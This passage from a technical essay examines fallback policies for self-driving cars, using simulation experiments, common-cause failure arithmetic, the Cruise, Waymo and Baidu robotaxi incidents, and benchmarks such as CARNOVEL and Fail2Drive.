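Lecerf and colleagues trained both policies only with aggressive drivers, then tested them on 200 different combinations of aggressive and cooperative ones. The policies had therefore not encountered cooperative drivers in training, and a cooperative driver may still be in the junction when an aggressive one would have left. The only penalty in a successful run is 0.1 points per time step, so the run's duration can be calculated from its score.

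| Controller | Success rate | Mean score when successful | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary policy alone | 0.496 | −1.200 | 12.0 |
| Fallback alone, normal starts | 0.885 | −1.500 | 15.0 |
| Fallback alone, half its starts from the buffer | 0.954 | −1.466 | 14.7 |
| Both policies with the planner, normal starts | 0.890 | −1.380 | 13.8 |
| Both policies with the planner, half the fallback's starts from the buffer | 1.000 | −1.238 | 12.4 |

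The complete controller had no collisions and took only 0.4 steps longer on average than the primary policy. The better of the two fallbacks took 2.7 steps longer. The comparison puts these alternatives at more of a disadvantage than it seems to, because each average covers only successful runs. The primary policy crashed in half of the tests, and its average omits them, whereas the complete controller's average includes every test.

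The times also suggest that the controller often used the fallback for a brief correction and then returned to the primary policy. It averaged 12.4 steps, but would have averaged about 13.3 if it had taken 12.0 steps wherever the primary policy succeeds and 14.7 elsewhere. If it did switch back, it also relied on hand-offs to the primary policy, which had no special training for them.

The new starting states improved results. Without them, the complete controller (the planner and both policies) did hardly better than the fallback alone (0.890 against 0.885). With them, the fallback's success rate rose by about 7 percentage points when it was tested alone, with no hand-offs, and the complete controller's rose by 11. Part of the benefit therefore came from a generally more robust fallback, and the rest probably came from better hand-offs.

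The result is weaker as evidence about unforeseen events. Cooperative drivers were new to the policies, but the planner's model already contained both types, so the contingency was foreseen for the system as a whole. The planner only had to identify each driver's type. Lecerf and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's predictions of other drivers are simple. The simulation also assumed that the car detects every vehicle and which way it is going, and carries out every action exactly.

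The numbers are also less certain than a perfect score suggests. The researchers averaged four runs, but all four used the same random seed, so the runs don't show how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained. Even 200 independent turns without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 1.5%.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better test would use events missing from both training and the planner's model, such as a driver who stops in the middle of the junction or a fault that shifts every position estimate. Researchers would train perhaps 20 pairs of policies from different seeds. They would compare these with single robust policies trained on the same total experience.

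Researchers could then save the state at every step of the primary policy's runs and restart from each one, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did with the robot arm. All 3,000 restarts that team checked reproduced the original movements exactly. From each saved state, the researchers would test four responses: continuing with the primary policy, switching to a fallback trained with normal starts, switching to one trained with buffer starts, and braking to a stop. They could then identify the last moment at which each response still works.

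The most important comparison would be with a perfect trigger that uses these results to switch at the best possible moment. If the agent still crashed as often as it would with a single robust policy, the problem would be the fallback, and better monitors would not help. If the perfect trigger prevented most collisions but triggers based on simulations, learned risk estimates, ensembles and calibrated alarms did not, the problem would be detection. Each real trigger should also outperform a simple clock and random alarms at the same false-alarm rate. If a real trigger performed nearly as well as the perfect one on events outside its model, and the agent had fewer collisions than with the single policy without losing much time, that would be strong evidence for giving the agent a second policy.

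## When the fallback fails too or causes harm

A trigger that works perfectly doesn't help if the event that disabled the primary policy also disables the fallback. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables two supposedly separate systems.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose the primary policy and the fallback each fail once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same run once in a million. Now suppose that a share $\kappa$ of each policy's failures has a cause that defeats both. With $p=0.001$ as the failure rate of each policy,

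$$P(\text{both fail})=\kappa p+\big[(1-\kappa)p\big]^2.$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail about once in | Chance that the fallback fails when the primary does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 runs | 0.1% |
| 1% | 91,000 runs | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9,900 runs | 10% |
| 50% | 2,000 runs | 50% |

When a tenth of failures have a common cause, both policies fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent, though the pair is still ten times as reliable as one policy alone. Removing nine-tenths of the failures that affect only the fallback would reduce joint failures by less than 1%, while removing nine-tenths of the shared causes would make joint failures about nine times rarer.

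The main policy and its fallback can fail together even if they share no defect. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, each policy independently fails in 10% of those, and neither fails elsewhere. Each policy then fails once in 1,000 runs. Both fail in the same run once in 10,000, because the same situations are hard for both. If their failures were unrelated, this would happen only once in a million runs.

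### Twenty-seven separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. N-version programming relies on this assumption: several versions run in parallel, and a voter accepts the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested it. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs.

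Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, according to a summary by Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. If failures had been independent, two versions that each failed on 1,000 of the million inputs would both have failed on only about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that errors were not independent for their problem.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment used only one programming problem, so it cannot establish how often other programs fail together, but it does show that separate development is not enough to make failures independent. A primary policy and a fallback trained in the same simulator, with the same sensors and the same model of other drivers, have more in common than those 27 programs did.

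Testing is also a poor way to prove independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability life-critical systems need. For example, engineers would need about three million runs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that joint failures occur less than once in a million runs.

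### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

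According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software could either leave the road or stay still after a collision, depending on factors such as who was involved and which part of the car they hit. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and chose its fallback, pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software made this decision because it was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

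The primary policy and the fallback relied on the same weak tracking, which probably contributed to both the late braking and the wrong choice of fallback. The car stopped tracking the woman reliably about two seconds before it hit her, although its sensors still picked her up at times. By Koopman's account, it could have avoided hitting her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. At impact, the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar (laser sensors), and the collision software depended on the tracking data from just before.

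Cruise paused its driverless fleet and changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a collision would be rare for any one car, but if 950 cars, the number of systems in the recall, each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one every three and a half months to three years.

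### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The fallback is to wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

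In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. Requests began to rise well above the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

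Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages because only a few cars needed help at once, but in this power cut many did. The power cut also reached Waymo's own facilities, so the company had already begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m.

The power cut also made each stopped car more harmful. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews at two incidents, including the fire that had caused the power cut. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. In the earlier notation, the power cut raised both the chance of a failure and $L$, the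 loss from one.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Both changes would help in another blackout, but they would help less if something else caused mass requests, such as an earthquake that blocks roads.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The cars stopped where they were, some in the fast lane, instead of pulling over, according to Tech Brew (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries.

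Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a 凤凰网科技 column published a hundred days later, more specifically attributes it to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a stop in place. This is not an official finding. If it is right, the loss of contact that triggered the fallback also prevented remote workers from moving the cars. The fallback may have been designed for one car with a bad connection, but it stopped the whole group at once.

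Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan, and its cars returned to some outlying districts in August. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fault could recur.

Chinese regulators also responded, suspending robotaxi authorisations for several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). The 凤凰网科技 column describes a June draft of a mandatory national standard, which requires a car to manage safely with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. The government released the standard in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

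A simpler shared cause is an empty battery, which prevents a car from carrying out any fallback that requires it to move, however many it has stored. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026.

### When a stop is not a safe state

Cruise's car should have stayed still instead of moving, and the cars in Wuhan should probably have moved. Both responses were meant to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state described earlier. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the original model for this condition was a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside active lanes, and he considers the concept "hopelessly confused" now.

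Where a self-driving car should stop after a fault depends on facts that the fault may prevent it from detecting. A car that loses contact with the cloud can still use its cameras to find the shoulder and pull over. If it does the same after a collision, it could drag a person trapped underneath whom it failed to detect. A fixed rule to stop in place or to pull over would therefore not be safe in both cases.

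### Fallbacks that use other sensors

One remedy is to give the fallback different sources of information from the main system, so that the same fault is less likely to disable both. For example, the "blind safe stop" described earlier relies on wheel-speed and steering sensors.

Such a stop is safe only if, when the car lost its sensors, it was in a state from which it could avoid harm without observing other road users. Control engineers call the set of these states an "eyes-closed" safety kernel. For example, if a car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, its last reliable image must show those 50 metres clear. It must also show nobody within 10 metres of the far end, because a pedestrian could walk that far in the time the car takes to stop. At 10 m/s, the car needs only 12.5 metres of clear road, and the pedestrian could cover only 5 metres before the car stops.

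A car that stays in this set has to slow down near people even when all its sensors work. It incurs this penalty whether or not a sensor fails, as with $k$ in the earlier calculation. Slowing down protects against sensors that stop working but not against sensors that give wrong readings. If the last image placed an oncoming car 10 metres too far away, as in the left turn, the blind stop would rely on the same wrong position. Wheel-speed sensors also mismeasure the car's movement when its wheels slip on ice.

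The Cruise crash provides some evidence that a different sensor can help. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so a front wheel began to spin. A wheel sensor detected the slip and the car entered a degraded mode that brought it to a stop, although its software still had not recognised that anyone was underneath. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. However, the sensor reacted only after the dragging had begun.

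### Several fallbacks in order of preference

A car can also store several fallbacks and use the best one that is still available. It might first try to leave the road, then pull onto the shoulder, and stop in its lane only if it can do neither. This order would suit a car that has lost its connection but still has working sensors, though it should be different after a collision.

Suppose that moving while someone is trapped causes a loss of 100, while waiting in the lane causes an average loss of 1 from the risk that another vehicle hits the car. If $r$ is the chance that someone is trapped, moving is better only when

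$$100\,r<1,\quad\text{or}\quad r<0.01.$$

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a car should stay still after hitting something it cannot identify. Even a small chance that a person is underneath outweighs a substantial traffic risk. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote help after a collision, and argues that the car should not move until it has clearly established where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving.

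A ranked list of fallbacks works only if the car correctly identifies its situation. Zheng and colleagues point out that a response triggered by an inferred event is only as reliable as the inference. The Cruise car had two fallbacks, and its software selected the wrong one because it misclassified the collision. A longer list would have added more ways to choose wrongly, unless engineers had also made "stay still" the default when the evidence conflicted.

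### Limiting the demand for remote help

A fleet can become stuck even when every car follows its instructions. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, who can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every 80 minutes, which makes 10 requests a minute, half of what the workers can handle.

In a power cut, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes. The first requests arrive at 40 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. The growth slows as more cars stand still, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It ends when 400 cars are moving and 400 are waiting:

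$$\frac{400\text{ moving cars}}{20\text{ minutes}}=20\text{ requests a minute}.$$

Each car then waits about 20 minutes for an answer. To prevent this, the company could employ at least twice as many remote workers, keep fewer than 400 cars in the area, or halve the number of requests. It would also need some spare capacity, since requests do not arrive evenly. A company that doubles its fleet without adding workers loses this protection even if its software doesn't change.

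SFMTA asks regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with their fleet and service area, and to test those plans with city agencies. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants rules on how companies use remote assistance. Outsiders cannot yet check Waymo's remote-assistance capacity. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

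Extra workers don't help if the network fails. Each car therefore needs a response it can carry out on its own when no answer comes, such as turning at the next safe junction and parking. After a collision, the car should stay still, however long the wait.

### Why stopping may still be right

Defenders of stopping can reply that these cases are memorable because they are unusual, and that a stationary car cannot run into anyone and gives people time to find out what is wrong. The closest data come from the San Francisco power cut. Waymo reported that more than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

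These figures are good evidence that a car can usually recover from a stop, but weaker evidence that stopping was the right choice, because Waymo has not disclosed how long the cars obstructed traffic. A car that drove on after 40 minutes counts among the 96%, even if it had held up an ambulance. It is also unknown how many crashes would have occurred if the cars had crossed the dark junctions without asking.

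*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo also cites data showing that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause serious-injury crashes. That comparison covers the whole driving system, so it cannot isolate the effect of stopping.

The reply is persuasive for a single uncertain car on a slow street. It is less persuasive on an elevated ring road, and it doesn't apply to a whole fleet, because traffic can pass one stopped car much more easily than a hundred. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said, as quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

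### What evidence would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure how often a common cause makes both policies fail by giving them the same faults, such as shifted position estimates, a wrong map or a lost connection, and counting how often the fallback fails when the primary policy does. If the fallback never failed in 300 such cases, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate in such cases is at most about 1%. This is far more practical than waiting for joint failures in millions of ordinary runs, but the result applies only to the kinds of fault tested.

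Finding out whether stopping is safe would require a record of every stop, including its trigger, location and duration, and whether it caused a crash or delayed anyone. Simulations starting from the same recorded state could then estimate what would have happened if the car had driven on or pulled over. SFMTA has asked for the number, duration and location of stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for this information in its regular reports. If stopping caused less harm than the alternatives even when many cars stopped together, it would be the right default. If most of the harm came from a few mass stoppages, companies would do better to invest in fallbacks that work without remote help.

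## Measuring the benefit against unforeseen failures

Researchers can give both policies the same fault and count how often they fail together, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. The third dispute is therefore whether these tests can show protection against events that no designer foresaw. Sceptics say they cannot, and they are right that researchers cannot test an agent on events that nobody has imagined. But researchers can at least test how it copes with events that they know about and it has never met.

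### Six measures on a small example

Suppose researchers test a car on 100 left turns. Nothing goes wrong in 90 of them, and the other 10 contain a surprise absent from training. A fast crossing takes 10 seconds and a slow one takes 13. The loss from a turn is its duration in seconds, or 100 if the car crashes.

The primary policy crashes in five of the ten surprise turns. The fallback on its own crashes in one of those five. The combined system uses the fallback in all ten surprise turns but switches too late in one of them, so it crashes twice. It also takes half a second longer on ordinary turns, because it has to keep the fallback available. A perfect selector is given each policy's result in advance and picks the better policy for every turn.

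| Measure | Primary alone | Fallback alone | Both, with a real trigger | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Average time of successful turns | 10.0 s | 13.0 s | 10.7 s | 10.1 s |
| Expected total cost per turn | 14.5 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Performance cost when nothing goes wrong | 0 s | 3.0 s | 0.5 s | 0 s |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over the worst 5% of turns | 100 | 30.4 | 47.8 | 30.4 |

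Of the three real controllers, the primary policy has the fastest successful turns, the fallback has the fewest failures, and the combined system has the lowest total cost. If the penalty for a crash were more than about 240 instead of 100, using the fallback all the time would have a lower total cost than the combined system. Every controller crashes at least once, so the worst case doesn't distinguish them, but the average over the worst 5%, which is the conditional value at risk used earlier for branching plans, does.

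As with the left-turn scores of Lecerf and colleagues, the average over successful turns is misleading because it leaves out the primary policy's crashes. Researchers can avoid this by assigning a stated loss to each crash and averaging over all runs, or by comparing times only on turns that every controller completed.

### Isolating the fallback's contribution

In the example, adding the fallback and its trigger to the primary policy lowers the expected cost by 2.0. Researchers also need to test the fallback alone. If it were nearly as fast as the primary policy, the car could use it on every turn without a trigger.

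The perfect selector shows how much better the same two policies could do. It lowers the cost by a further 1.5, of which about 0.9 comes from avoiding the late switch, 0.45 from faster ordinary turns, and 0.15 from not switching when the primary policy would have survived. The one remaining crash happens on a turn that neither policy can handle, so only a better policy would prevent it. Researchers can make this comparison only in simulation, because they have to replay the same turn with each policy.

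Crashes are rare, so Zheng and colleagues recommend also reporting measures that vary even when nobody crashes. These include the smallest distance to a collision, how often and how abruptly a safety filter intervenes, and the time from a fault to a minimal risk condition. For planners with branches, they propose the share of planned contingency manoeuvres that the car actually carries out. A low share does not prove that the planner is too cautious, because if a neighbouring car has a 10% chance of cutting in, a good planner will carry out the cut-in branch about one time in ten.

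### Tests with held-out changes

To imitate a surprise, researchers leave some change out of training and then test the trained agent on it. For example, Kumar and colleagues increased the forces on a robot's joints until every policy failed. This shows the range over which a second policy helps, but only for one kind of disturbance. Researchers can also replace the other drivers with ones who behave differently than those in training, which tests the agent's assumptions about people. Degraded sensors are an especially important test for fallbacks, because the same false reading can mislead both the main policy and the fallback. Unfamiliar road layouts or objects test whether the agent has learned general rules or only its training examples.

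The change has to be absent from anything used to develop the agent, including the planner's model, the runs used to calibrate the trigger and the tests used to choose settings. Once engineers have adjusted the agent in response to the results, the change is no longer unforeseen. Researchers should also check that some driver can handle the scene, since an unavoidable failure provides no evidence about the fallback.

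### Robust imitative planning

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) proposes a planner for novel scenes and a benchmark to test it. The planner, robust imitative planning (RIP), uses an ensemble of $K$ neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of recordings of an expert driver. Network $k$ estimates $q_k(y\mid x)$, the likelihood that the expert would drive trajectory $y$ in scene $x$.

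A planner with a single network can be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene. RIP consults all the networks and chooses a trajectory in one of two ways:

$$y_{\text{worst}}=\arg\max_y\;\min_k\;\log q_k(y\mid x),\qquad y_{\text{avg}}=\arg\max_y\;\frac1K\sum_k\log q_k(y\mid x).$$

The worst-case version scores each trajectory by the lowest value any network gives it, and the averaging version weights all the networks equally. If the car has a destination, the planner adds a term that favours trajectories ending near it. The table gives invented values of $\log q_k$ for three networks at an odd-angled junction. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

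| Trajectory | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn sharply | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6.0 |
| Go straight on | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6.0 |
| Turn gently | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.7 |

A planner that relied on network 1 would turn sharply, and one that relied on network 2 would go straight. Both versions of RIP turn gently, an option to which no network assigns a very low probability.

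Like the ensembles described earlier, RIP treats disagreement among its networks as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. It measures their disagreement about a trajectory as

$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the example, this is 0.2 for the gentle turn and 12.7 for the sharp one. If the networks disagree strongly even about the chosen trajectory, an adaptive version, AdaRIP, signals an expert to take over as the fallback and learns from what the expert does. Filos and colleagues note that the car could switch to a safe default policy instead. RIP itself has no second policy, so it is an example of the single robust policy that some researchers prefer.

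### CARNOVEL

Filos and colleagues first tested RIP on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, where its trajectories were closer to the human drivers' than those of earlier methods. Because they could not control how the test scenes differed from the training scenes, they built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Agents learn from CARLA's autopilot in one town, then drive on roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles, none of which occurred in training.

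CARNOVEL has three scores for how an agent handles novelty. The detection score is the correlation between an agent's uncertainty and its infractions over four-second windows. The recovery score is the percentage of novel manoeuvres that an agent completes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail. The adaptation score is the rise in success rate as the expert supplies more demonstrations.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each planner reached its destination without an infraction.

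| Planner | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by cheating | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Deep imitative model (one network) | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, averaging the networks | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP, worst-case network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Learning by cheating and the deep imitative model had both scored almost 100% on an earlier CARLA test in a town they had not seen. A new town with familiar kinds of road evidently presents few situations that these methods can't handle. RIP did better than every earlier method in all three settings. At roundabouts it about doubled the best earlier success rate, but still failed more than half the time.

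To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and measured the agent's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement among RIP's networks gave a useful warning, but the deep imitative model's likelihood did not. AdaRIP's success rate on the hardest tasks rose as the autopilot supplied more demonstrations, though they acknowledge that AdaRIP learns inefficiently and may forget what it learned before.

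CARNOVEL's main strength is that it scores detecting a new situation separately from coping with it. The recovery score is close to what a fallback designer needs, since it counts success only where another policy fails. But the score depends on which methods the researchers choose for comparison, because weaker methods also fail in easy scenes. The detection score is less useful because it is a correlation, which does not give the false-alarm rate, and that rate largely determines whether switching to a fallback is worthwhile.

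### Driving benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Bench2Drive is now the usual closed-loop test for policies that drive from sensor data, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). "Closed-loop" means that the car's actions affect what it meets next. Bench2Drive has 220 routes in CARLA, each with one difficult situation. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without a traffic violation, and the driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compared 17 systems in November. The best, HiP-AD, had a driving score of 86.8 out of 100 and a success rate of 69.1%.

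These scores are a poor measure of fallbacks. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports efficiency separately. An overcautious fallback therefore loses few points unless the car runs out of time. The comfort score even favours stopping. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and time spent standing still, which fell to 0.06 when they scored comfort per metre driven.

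They also found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often overrides a model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. When they turned off this override on a ten-route subset, the UniAD model's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the VAD model's score barely changed. In effect, UniAD had a second controller that the benchmark did not account for. With the standard controller, a car that ignored its sensors and drove at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6.

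Other benchmarks use recordings of real streets. NAVSIM takes a single plan from the policy and scores it over the next four seconds, so it cannot test a change of plan partway through. Its second version adds restarts from disturbed positions, which test recovery to some extent. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded streets so that the car can leave the recorded path. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports a HUGSIM score of 32.2% for a model that uses memory instead of cameras and 36.4% for a similar model with cameras. If a model can score almost as well without cameras, the test probably contains few unexpected events that require a response.

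Two newer collections focus on rare events. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that models that reason in words handled recorded rare scenes better than standard models, but most average scores were still at levels that indicate ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. The other collection, NavSafe-∞, simulates 280 dangerous situations in 28 categories from real driving logs. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that a new method for choosing among a planner's trajectories raised the success rate on NavSafe-∞ from 29.4% to 31.1%. In another simulator, AlpaSim, the same method improved the overall score even though collisions rose slightly, so researchers should publish collision rates separately from overall scores.

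### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of unfamiliar events. It uses 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other a changed version of it. The changed routes include 17 new kinds of scenario, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, and developers may not train on any of these scenarios.

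Seven learned driving models had success rates that were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state completed 95% of these routes, so they were solvable. The four strongest models did worst when they needed unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road on it. All four models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including one with laser sensors that could measure the distance to the wall.

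Gerstenecker and colleagues observe that the models kept following their lane in unfamiliar situations instead of stopping or waiting. This is good evidence that a learned policy does not necessarily acquire a fallback by itself. It also suggests that even a simple stop would have helped in some scenes, although Fail2Drive does not score fallbacks separately.

### A comparison with and without a fallback

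*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that adds a fallback to an existing driving policy without retraining it. A rule-based checker examines each trajectory the primary policy proposes. If the checker rejects them all, a language model that can interpret images chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and the checker examines that too. The table shows results on Fail2Drive as the researchers added one part at a time.

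| Configuration | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker and a cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The full system with perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The cautious fallback cut collisions by almost 80% but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that stops may not finish its route. The recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate but almost tripled the collisions, so whether they are an improvement depends on how serious a crash is, as in the invented example. When the system chose the manoeuvres at random, it succeeded slightly less often than with the cautious fallback and had four times as many collisions, which suggests that a varied set of fallbacks is of little use without a good way to choose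 among them.

The researchers also tried six other safety layers on the same primary policy, including an adaptation of the fast alarm and slow planner described earlier. All six lowered the success rate, from 63.8% to between 46% and 61%, but three raised the driving score. Reporting only one of these measures could make any of those three layers look like a benefit or a failure.

This is the most informative recent comparison for fallbacks, but none of its five configurations uses the fallback alone or a perfect selector. The developers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles specifically for Fail2Drive, so they had prepared the system for the general kinds of surprise it would meet.

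### The limits of counting

A test with no failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 1.5% mentioned earlier for 200 clean left turns. Researchers would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions match those of later use.

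The second assumption is the harder one to meet for surprises. Ten thousand runs with the same fallen tree cover only one kind of event. To find out how an agent handles new kinds, researchers have to count kinds instead of runs. If an agent coped with all 17 kinds of scenario in Fail2Drive, the upper bound on the share of kinds it fails on would still be about 16%. Even this bound holds only if the 17 are a random sample of all possible surprises, and nobody can draw such a sample.

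In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to road tests. Driving in America caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about twelve and a half years.

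That calculation dates from when test fleets were small. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would cover the distance in two and a half years. But the software would change many times in that period, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each change that affects safety. For a fallback, counting takeovers is more efficient than counting miles. If the fallback took over once every 10,000 miles, three million miles would include 300 takeovers. If none failed, that would be enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate per takeover.

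### What robotaxi records can show

Robotaxi companies now have enough mileage to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, as Waymo does, but these comparisons don't show how much a fallback helps. Suppose one company's cars get into danger twice per million miles and the fallback prevents a crash half the time, while another company's cars get into danger 20 times and the fallback prevents a crash 95% of the time. Both companies have one crash per million miles, but the second depends far more on its fallback.

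Public records also show the harm that fallbacks do more clearly than the good. When a car drags a pedestrian or blocks an ambulance, investigators can trace the harm to the software's response, but a crash that a fallback prevented does not appear in crash statistics. Critics who rely on incident reports therefore have a biased sample, and so do companies that publish only their overall crash rates.

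Estimates based on rare events also have wide margins of error. Cruise's one collision in about 123,560 left turns is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between one in 22,000 and one in 4.9 million.

Companies could use their own logs to simulate each takeover again with the primary policy left in control. The difference in crashes would estimate the fallback's effect, as long as the simulated road users reacted realistically. Companies could also randomly assign cars one of two fallbacks, such as different rules for when to pull over, when nobody knows which is safer. They could not responsibly turn off the fallback in half of their cars for comparison.

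### Simulated surprises, proofs and road experience

Supporters of simulation point out that it is the only safe way to run the same surprise with and without a fallback. Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they accept that testing can never fully resolve the problem of rare events. This seems right. A failure in a realistic simulated scene is strong evidence against a fallback, but a success in simulation is only weak evidence for it.

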